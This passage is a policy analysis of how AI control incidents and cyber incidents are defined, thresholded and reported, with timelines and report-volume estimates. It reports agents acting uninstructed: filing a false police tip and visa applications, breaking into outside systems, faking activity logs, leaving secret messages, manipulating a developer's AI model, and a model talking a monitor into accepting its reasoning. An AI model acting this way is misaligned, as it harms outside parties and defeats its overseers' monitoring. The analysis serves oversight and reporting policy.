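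Anthropic said that in the Philadelphia case the model seemed to have "only been producing example content for the task", with no aim of misleading anyone. That may well be right, and it helps in deciding how to retrain the model. But the October definition does not test for intent, which is sensible because a police department has to deal with a false tip whatever the model was trying to do.

It is less clear that these events were significant. Anthropic said that all these cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. "Fraudulent" seems too strong for applications that nobody intended to file. But while one submission to a live government system might be trivial, 20 together are hard to dismiss.

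The definitions have no obvious category for cases where an agent completes an unauthorised action with small consequences. The near-miss category does not fit, because it covers events that stopped short of a control incident, and here the agent completed the action.

### Six events under the two definitions

The table applies both definitions to six kinds of event. The definition in the middle column requires harm to someone or improper access, while the one in the right-hand column depends on what the agent did and who told it to.

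| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals model weights | Yes, and the developer is the victim | No, unless an agent copied the weights out on its own |
| A user jailbreaks a model and misuses it | Only if the user attacks a computer system with the model's help, and then for the owner of that system | No, because the user directed the model |
| A prompt injection steers an agent | Yes, as an attack on the AI system | No, because an adversary directed the agent |
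| An agent enters an outside system uninstructed | Yes, for the owner of that system | Yes, for the agent's operator |
| An agent sends false information uninstructed | Usually not | Yes, if the action is significant |
| A model deceives someone only inside a test | No | Usually not, but yes if it misled the real testers, and possibly a near miss |

Misuse fits the two definitions worst. When a person gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the developer's systems are undamaged and the model has followed instructions, so the event may meet neither definition. Yet it could be more dangerous than anything else in the table. Raunak and Cihon's broader category would have included it.

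Whether a model's deception during a test counts as an incident depends on whom it deceived. In one set of simulations, Anthropic found models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts. It called the results early warning signs and "not real-world incidents". The companies in such simulations are fictional, so the model breaks no real limits. But a model that hides something from the people running the test compromises actual human oversight, so its deception counts even in a laboratory.

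Simulated misconduct is also hard to interpret. After the summer's intrusions, Anthropic recreated the conditions in simulation and ran its models again. Two models did harmful things less often than Claude Mythos 5, but still at rates that the company found concerning. Both did them only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world. A government that received every such finding as an incident report would have trouble picking out the cases that mattered.

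### When nobody knows the cause

The definition of "uninstructed" works only if somebody can establish who or what directed the agent, and prompt injection makes this difficult. In an indirect injection, an adversary puts instructions in a web page, email or document for an AI system to read. The attack works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to a Center for Internet Security report summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

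The agencies classify an agent that obeys such text as instructed, and they classify an agent with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. This makes sense because prompt injection involves a hostile outsider, so the ordinary aims of cyber reporting apply. Raunak and Cihon also listed prompt injection among the attacks on AI systems. Counting every injected agent as a control incident would mix reports of models that depart from their instructions with reports of models that follow an attacker's instructions.

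Suppose an agent with web access sends a false complaint to a regulator, and the operator notices the next morning. The agent might have misunderstood its task, or it might have read a page where someone had planted instructions, and the complaint would look the same in both cases.

Evidence of what a model did and why is often poor. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on the report from NIST's May workshop, notes that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may not capture prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the event, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the problems that existing incident frameworks do not handle adequately.

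Finding the cause may also take much longer than the 72 hours CIRCIA allows. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published its technical report more than five weeks after recognising its own agents. A company with fewer staff or less complete records may never reach a firm conclusion.

Sometimes uncertainty about the cause does not affect the duty to report. CISA's proposed definition applies regardless of cause, so a hospital whose agent leaked patient records would have to report the leak whether the agent went wrong by itself or followed an attacker's instructions.

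The gap appears when an agent does something that harms no computer system. If a hidden instruction on a web page had led Anthropic's model to file the 20 visa applications, they would not have been a control incident, because an adversary would have directed the model. They would probably not have been a "substantial" cyber incident under CIRCIA's proposed rule either, since the State Department's systems were unharmed. Whether the applications counted as an incident would therefore depend on whether an injection had occurred, which might be impossible to establish. A developer also has a reason to favour the injection theory, because it makes the company a victim rather than the source of the problem.

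One event can also have both causes. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that investigators found no resulting harm. In one run an agent used false identities to press a software developer to accept malicious code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent also planted text meant to manipulate the developer's own AI assistant.

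The institute's agent did this without being told to, so for the institute it was a control incident. If the planted text had worked, the developer's assistant would have been following an adversary, in this case another AI agent acting uninstructed, and he would have had a cybersecurity incident. Anthropic had trained the model but was not its operator, the party whose limits count under the October definition.

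TechRadar's contributor calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. That criticism is fair if companies use the definition to decide whether to tell anyone about an incident, but too harsh if the aim is to sort incidents after an investigation, when the distinction is useful.

A simple remedy would be to treat an unexplained action as a control incident until the operator has evidence that someone else directed it. The operator could correct the classification later, as companies do with early cyber reports. The October practices would help it find that evidence, since they call for preserving logs, records of the agent's reasoning and records of actions that controls blocked. The agencies also advise having people verify the key facts and having models from a different family cross-check them.

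### One report or two?

NIST faces the same choice in its plan to revise SP 800-61, its standard guide to handling incidents. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), concerns cybersecurity. NIST's report on the May workshop says that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a "possible Part B" would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines. The guide does not oblige organisations to report incidents, but the way it divides them would probably influence the reporting forms that governments design.

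The main argument for two categories is that the two kinds of incident need different responses. After a break-in, a company closes the entry point, replaces stolen credentials and looks for the intruder. After a control incident, the October practices call for pausing similar agents and checking whether they behaved in the same way. If the incident happened during training, the developer also has to recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. None of this would help a water utility that has lost its customer database, so the utility's guidance should leave it out.

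Separate categories would also keep control incidents visible. Analysts could easily overlook a few dozen accounts of agents exceeding their instructions among the cyber reports that CISA expects each year. Cyber analysts look for signs of an adversary, such as malicious files or internet addresses, which the visa applications would not have contained. The October practices therefore advise developers to focus their voluntary reports on the unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them, not only on compromised systems.

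The case for one report is that the two kinds of incident often happen together, and the company may not know which one it has. The Vanguard USA describes two channels under the October practices. Companies send CISA whatever the law requires, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the National Security Agency. In a repeat of the July attack, Hugging Face's account could go to CISA while OpenAI's went to the other two agencies. Unless the agencies compared the accounts, each would have only part of the story, and perhaps none would realise that both accounts described the same attack.

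In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, puts all events under the heading "AI incident" in its response guidebook, then divides them into those with intentional and unintentional causes. This works better in the first hours because staff can start responding before they know the cause. However, it is little help in deciding which events are serious enough to report to a government.

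Most arguments for separating AI incidents from cyber incidents concern the investigation and recovery, while most arguments for combining them concern the first report. NIST can therefore write guidance in two parts without making companies choose between two forms. The Eurasia Review article proposes that near-miss reports record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A company could fill in all five before it knows the cause, then add the cause in a supplement. The receiving agency could send the report to cyber specialists, AI specialists or both, and match a victim's account with an operator's.

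Misuse would still need separate treatment. NIST's possible Part B groups it with malfunction, but the responses have little in common. A developer deals with a criminal user by closing the account and perhaps calling the police, and with a disobedient agent by stopping it and changing the model's training or supervision.

The wording of new laws will also matter. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If the bill uses "security incident" only in its cyber law sense, a supplier whose AI agent filed false forms with another department could comply without reporting it.

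## Which AI events should be reportable?

The October definition of a control incident comes from voluntary guidance, so it doesn't require anyone to report. Laws and bills that create reporting duties use three other types of test. A harm-based threshold depends on what happened to people, property or computer systems. A behaviour-based threshold depends on what a model did, whether or not anyone was harmed. A capability-based threshold depends on what a model could do, even if it has never done it.

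### What the laws and the Moran bill cover

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four categories:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
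3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

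The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a patient is harmed because a doctor acts on the result, the system has indirectly caused the harm. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, requires only a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused the harm.

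Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the EU definition somewhat ambiguous. They also note that it combines safety and rights in one reporting duty, which few of the systems they studied in other industries do.

Representative Moran's bill, still before Congress, has the widest list. According to the announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, developers would report theft of model weights and models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. They would also report capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, evidence that a model can on its own speed up the development of more powerful AI, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The Department of Commerce would set the detailed thresholds after consulting developers, academics and security experts.

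| Source | Reportable event | Type of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm-based |
| California, New York and Illinois | Deception of the developer | Behaviour-based, with an added condition about risk |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Harm-based |
| Moran bill | Evading oversight or resisting shutdown | Behaviour-based |
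| Moran bill | Theft of model weights | Harm-based in the cyber sense, since losing the weights is the harm |
| Moran bill | Dangerous cyber, weapons or self-improvement capabilities | Capability-based |
| October practices (voluntary) | Control incident | Behaviour-based |

A harm-based threshold is the easiest to apply, because a death or a power cut is hard to dispute. But a government will usually hear about a large disaster without a report, as Arnold and Llerena point out in their objection to the state laws. Waiting for actual harm is workable under CIRCIA because a report from one victim helps CISA warn the next, and because most reportable incidents would be far less serious than 50 deaths.

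A capability-based threshold gives the earliest warning, since nothing needs to have gone wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra over what it considered a critical cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Moran's bill would probably have required OpenAI to report that finding if Commerce had designated the model. California's incident definition would not have covered it, since no incident had happened. The weakness of a capability-based threshold is that a capability is a lasting property of a model, so later reports add little. Once one developer has reported that its model can break into industrial systems, the next ten models will probably be able to do it too.

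Behaviour-based thresholds fall in between. They are the most natural fit for incidents that a model causes, but they are the hardest to write, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### The Hugging Face attack under California's definition

The attack killed and injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, which rules out three of the four categories. Arnold and Llerena broke the fourth, deception, into elements and applied them to what the public knew in July.

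**Deception of the developer.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the company. But they may have just been using every means available to solve the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they had done. Arnold and Llerena add that deception is notoriously hard to define when it depends on an AI agent's "intentions".

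The evidence for this element later became stronger. METR's August report found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs comes very close to deceptive subversion of monitoring, whatever the agents' intentions.

**An unplanned setting.** The incident happened during an evaluation, and the definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exclusion broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of an unplanned setting was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and was not trying to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

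Their interpretation fits the wording better. The exclusion covers tests of "this behavior", meaning deception, not everything that happens during a test. Under KQED's interpretation, almost any misconduct during testing would be exempt, and developers switch off a model's safeguards most often during testing.

Arnold and Llerena consider a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking by autonomous agents raises the potential damage, but so do most improvements in AI. An intrusion that causes limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than a mass-casualty event.

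The opposing argument is that SB 53's list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the July agents did versions of both. But the definition doesn't give a baseline for "increased" risk. An attack might reveal more risk than OpenAI had assumed in June, but no more than a well-informed outsider already expected.

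An incident must meet every element to be reportable, so doubt about any one of them lowers the chance that it qualifies. Suppose a developer's lawyers put the chance of deception at 80%, of an unplanned setting at 80% and of increased catastrophic risk at 30%. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is about 19%.

California officials concluded that the attack was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence about the logs, so he may have judged the deception element on weaker evidence than is available now. His office receives the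 reports, but the attorney general enforces the law and has announced an investigation into the attack.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the other incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when the law passed in 2025.

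The result is different in the EU, where OpenAI did notify authorities of the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. This doesn't prove that the Act required notification, because a company can notify a regulator as a precaution. None of the four harms in the EU definition obviously matches the attack, although the Code of Practice separately lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events that its signatories report.

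### Can a developer know enough to report?

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that California's definition is circular. A developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or whether it is a sign of greater danger to the public, until someone investigates. A report is meant to start that investigation and let the government take part in it. A threshold that depends on the investigation's results will exclude the cases where a report would be most useful.

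Cyber law mostly avoids this problem. A hospital whose records have been encrypted by an attacker can see that they are unavailable, so it doesn't need to know who did it or what they wanted before it reports to CISA.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how much an event would change what the government and public believe about the risks. Reportable events could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capability, and failures of safety or security. Events involving loss of control or deception would be reportable, but reporting would no longer be limited to them. They think a wide scope is fair because current state laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. They would also let an agency revise the scope by rule, since some kinds of event stop being informative once people understand them.

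"Whatever would change people's beliefs" is a good principle for people writing a reporting threshold, but it would be a poor threshold itself, because an engineer who finds something odd can't be expected to know what a government already believes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends defining reportable incidents specifically enough for companies to apply the definitions consistently. The definitions should be tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm and written with input from the companies that must report. The Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones become hard to find. It also argues that vague definitions lead companies to interpret the rule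 differently, so their reports can't be compared. Smaller incidents and near misses would go through voluntary channels, like the agreement to share safety information that the Forum's members signed in March 2025.

The Forum published this in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and its members would bear the cost of any wider duty. But other industries provide good evidence for its point about vagueness. Wei and Heim report that when US rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied defects and gave investigators confusing answers. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Loopholes have a similar effect. When some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, companies didn't report cases in which thieves had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches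 fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

This evidence counts against the developers' current definition. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is narrow, but also vague enough that a company reluctant to report an event could easily argue that it doesn't qualify.

A precise definition can also be broad. The definition "an AI agent entered a computer system that its operator had no permission to use" is precise, but it requires no injury and does not depend on the agent's intentions. OpenAI could have applied it on 20 July, when it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It would not have covered Anthropic's visa applications, which involved no break-in, so a workable law would need several such descriptions. Moran's list takes this approach, although phrases like "attempt to evade human oversight" still leave a lot to interpretation.

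OpenAI has proposed wording of this kind. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, The Next Web reports. The law would apply if a model's actions "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that organisation's confidential data. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack, which had just embarrassed the company, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But it would not cover the false police tip in Philadelphia, the visa applications or a model's deception of its own developer.

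### Near misses

No binding US law on frontier AI requires developers to report near misses, events that could have become control incidents but didn't. GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

Extending reporting to internal use is the easier of the two extensions to justify. Many early proposals focused on models that companies had already released. For example, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a mandatory "post-deployment" scheme to protect national security. Such a scheme would probably have missed the July attack, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

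The argument for reporting near misses comes from industries where serious accidents are rare. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A regulator that sees only the harmful events has little to learn from. There is also some evidence that organisations which reduce their near misses have fewer accidents.

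The ratio may be different for AI, and Wei and Heim make their argument conditional on similar rates. But near misses are probably more informative in AI than in cybersecurity. CISA learns almost nothing from a blocked phishing email, because everybody receives them and they come from outside the organization reporting them. If an agent tries to make a payment it shouldn't and a control stops it, the attempt is evidence about a model that may be running in thousands of other places, some with weaker controls.

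It is less clear that the law should require developers to report near misses. Most near-miss systems are voluntary, according to Wei and Heim, and experts agree that nobody should be punished for reporting an event that did no harm. The best-known voluntary system, which covers US aviation, has collected more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system built on the same model attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Competition between AI developers could easily lead to similarly low participation, and the Forum's voluntary agreement does not commit its members to report anything to a government.

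Senator Edward Markey's bill for a new investigations board would also make near-miss reporting voluntary, with reports anonymised, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The reports would cover cybersecurity events that could have disrupted critical systems or exposed sensitive information, so many AI near misses would not qualify.

A mandatory duty would need a tighter definition than the "foreseeable or imminent risk" in the October practices, since every test of a powerful agent carries some foreseeable risk. One possible criterion is how many safeguards were left when the event was stopped. If an agent attempts something forbidden and the first of four controls blocks it, the safeguards have worked and the developer can simply record the event. If only the last control or luck prevented harm, the developer should report it. The Philadelphia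 tip would be reportable under this criterion, because nothing on Anthropic's side stopped it and only the police website's spam filter kept it from a detective.

### How many reports would there be?

Some fear that AI incident reporting would produce too many reports, a concern companies also raised about CIRCIA. Nobody had the data to assess this concern for AI until developers began to search their own records. Anthropic's search is the best available basis for an estimate.

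A reporting rule has to define what counts as one incident. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations. These incidents involved six runs, because four runs of the same test attacked the same company. A rule that counted each run separately would have recorded six incidents. If a rule counted each agent separately, the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, would have produced hundreds of reports.

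Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. The four incidents occurred over seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

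The incident rate depends almost entirely on the denominator. It was one in 47,000 runs in the first search and about one in 120 million transcripts in the wider one, mostly because the wider search added a huge number of harmless records. An annual count is more useful. Four incidents from January to July 2026 is about seven a year. The table multiplies this by ten, assuming that ten developers are covered and that each resembles Anthropic.

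| Threshold | Anthropic, January to July 2026 | Anthropic, per year | Ten developers, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's current definition, as officials have applied it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems | 4 | About 7 | About 70 |
| The same, plus near misses at 300 for each incident | Up to about 1,200 | Up to about 2,100 | Up to about 21,000 |

The middle row comes to between one and two reports a week, far fewer than the roughly 72 a day in CISA's estimates for CIRCIA. A threshold that also covered uninstructed actions without a break-in, such as the visa applications, would give a higher figure. TechRadar counted roughly 30 disclosed cases between July and October, or 80 with its contributor's guess at undisclosed ones. Over a full year, that would come to about 90 or 240 cases. Even 240 a year is only about one report every working day,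 which a small office could read carefully.

In the bottom row, ten companies would send 21,000 reports a year, almost as many as CISA expects from all its covered entities. The Forum's concern about useful reports getting lost is reasonable at that volume. But the ratio of 300 is the top of an estimate for hospitals, and no one knows the ratio for AI. A definition limited to near misses that got past all but the last safeguard would produce far fewer reports. If a carelessly written law made every transcript with signs of internet access reportable, one company could send 9.2 million, which would take more than 150,000 hours to read at a minute each.

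These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of mistake in the setup, so fixing that mistake may prevent most such incidents. On the other hand, a search misses any incident it fails to recognise. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed its most worrying incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this reasoning.

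Developers run more agents every year, and other companies may have searched less thoroughly for incidents. Still, the estimate would have to be more than 300 times too low before the middle threshold produced as many reports as CIRCIA.

### The incentive not to look

Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. If companies had been legally required to report every such discovery, and faced publicity and possible penalties for doing so, the easiest way for a less conscientious company to comply would have been not to search.

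Arnold and Llerena describe a version of this problem for formal risk assessments. If only an assessment's findings can trigger a duty to report, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to skip them or do them less thoroughly. The problem is worst for capability-based thresholds, because a developer usually learns what its model can do by testing it. It is least severe for harm-based thresholds, since an injured person may complain whether or not the company has tested anything.

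Some tests are designed to elicit bad behaviour. In one of Anthropic's simulations of the summer's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. If each of those runs counted as a reportable event, one careful experiment would produce more reports than a year of real incidents, and a company that never ran it would look safer. California's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception is a sensible response, as long as officials interpret it as narrowly as its wording allows.

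It is uncertain how strong the incentive is in practice. Developers have their own reasons to test, including customers, insurers and the fear of a worse incident later. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that reporting duties can improve conduct. Where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because firms became more careful. But thefts of personal data often come to light through customers or criminals, while an agent's conduct in a private test may never come to light unless the developer examines its own logs.

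The most direct remedy is to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. A law could make them test for specified behaviours and review a minimum share of their logs, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. OpenAI's August proposal would do part of this by requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Without a minimum standard, though, a company could comply by using a monitor that rarely finds anything.

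Regular summaries would also weaken the incentive. Arnold and Llerena favour immediate notice only for the most severe events. For many others, they favour periodic reports in which companies could combine and anonymise their findings. A developer that files a summary every quarter reveals less by adding one more near miss to it than by reporting that near miss separately.

California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets out in writing, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that makes none has nothing to summarise. If the summaries also had to state how many runs the developer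 had tested and how many logs it had reviewed, as Anthropic did voluntarily in July, officials could tell whether one that reported no incidents had looked for any.

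## When should a deadline start if nobody noticed the incident?

Even a developer that searches its own records may find an incident long after it happened. An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia's police on 18 July 2026, and the company learned of it 72 days later. In June an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government health website, and OpenAI did not find out until August. A 72-hour reporting deadline does not shorten these delays, because under nearly every rule the 72 hours begin only when somebody at the company knows something about the incident.

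### The words that start the clock

The table compares the main cyber rules with the AI ones. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for organisations such as hospitals and energy companies.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, cyber incidents | 72 hours | The company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred |
| CIRCIA, ransoms | 24 hours | The company pays |
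| NIS2 | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, a month more for a final report | "Becoming aware" of a significant incident |
| SEC rule for listed companies | Four business days | The company "determines" that the incident is material |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | "Discovering" a critical safety incident |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering the risk |
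| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | In the bill passed in June 2025, learning of the incident or of facts that support a "reasonable belief" in one |
| EU Code of Practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Signatories "become aware" that their model was involved |
| Moran bill (US Congress) | Seven days | Could change before the bill becomes law |

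A deadline that starts at "reasonable belief" can begin weeks before one that starts at "determination". Reasonable belief comes early because it requires evidence but not certainty. CISA explained in its 2024 proposal that a company might need some preliminary analysis first, but that this should take hours, not days, and would normally be done by technical staff rather than executives. A determination comes later and usually involves lawyers. To keep companies from postponing the deadline by postponing the decision, the SEC requires them to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it.

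When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office described it as giving developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred. That deadline could start when a developer's engineers first suspect an incident, or later, when its lawyers conclude that one occurred.

California's wording is the loosest. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days from discovery, but SB 53 doesn't define "discovery". A compliance guide on Mondaq tells companies' lawyers to define "discover" for themselves. It could mean when a monitoring program flags a transcript (the saved record of what a model did), when an engineer reads it, or when a lawyer decides that the event meets the legal definition of an incident. The company therefore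 has a large say in when its report is due.

Much of this wording comes from cyber law. New York's 72 hours and "reasonable belief" match CIRCIA's, and California's older data breach law uses "discovery" as its trigger. The EU's Code is based on product safety rules instead. Its limits of two, ten and 15 days follow Article 73 of the AI Act and match those in the EU's medical device rules. The Code adds a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

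A knowledge-based trigger suits both fields because somebody outside the reporting company's management is likely to raise the alarm, for example when a hospital can't open its files or a patient complains that an implant has failed. In the Australian and Philadelphia cases, nobody complained because nobody affected knew that a model was responsible.

### Two incidents and three dates

Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case, which start when the incident occurs, when the developer detects it, and when the developer notifies somebody. Separating these dates shows how long detection and notification each took. The table also includes the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July after searching its cybersecurity tests.

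| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Affected organisation notified | Delay in detection | Delay in notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 55 days | 29 days |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Up to about three months | 3 days |

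The fullest account of the Australian case is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California), the agent got into a website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of some internal program files, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

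OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full explanation, and conceded that it ought to have passed on its early findings without waiting.

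Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the whole delay was 84 days and called it "way too long", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. (It is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.) About two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the incident.

In Philadelphia, an even larger share of the delay came before Anthropic found the false tip. The police told reporters that Anthropic's model submitted it at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July during an automated test on randomly selected websites, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and stopped the test. It told the police on 7 October. They met the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). That meeting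 may be why ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notification to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks.

The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so a law that only made Anthropic report faster would have removed little of the delay.

Suppose that every rule covered both events, and that the developer had to tell the affected organisation by the same deadline. Counting from 12 August and 28 September gives these results:

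| Deadline | Services Australia would have heard | Philadelphia's police would have heard |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (NIS2 early warning) | 28 days sooner | 8 days sooner |
| 72 hours (CIRCIA, RAISE Act) | 26 days sooner | 6 days sooner |
| Five days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 24 days sooner | Does not apply |
| Seven days (Moran bill) | 22 days sooner | 2 days sooner |
| 15 days (SB 53) | 14 days sooner | No sooner |

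The SEC's rule would not have shortened either delay, because neither company had listed its shares by then and neither event looks material to an investor.

Any of the other deadlines would have helped Australia, but none would have shortened the 55 days before the clock started, and the difference between one day and seven is small by comparison. Even if a 24-hour deadline had been met, the Australian government would have waited 56 days. Politicians tend to argue about the number of hours, but in these cases the event that started the clock mattered more.

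Most of these rules send reports to a regulator, so OpenAI could have met a Californian deadline without telling Services Australia. On 9 October, US officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties too, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Victims who are notified late can also lose evidence. TechRadar's contributor points out that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its website on 15 September, 88 days after the access by its own calendar. An agency that kept its logs for 90 days would have had two days left to copy them.

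### How long do human intruders go unnoticed?

Late detection is an old problem in cybersecurity. Analysts call the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices "dwell time". Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median dwell time in the cases it investigated was 11 days in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about nine months, from the first poisoned updates in March 2020 until a security company noticed them that December.

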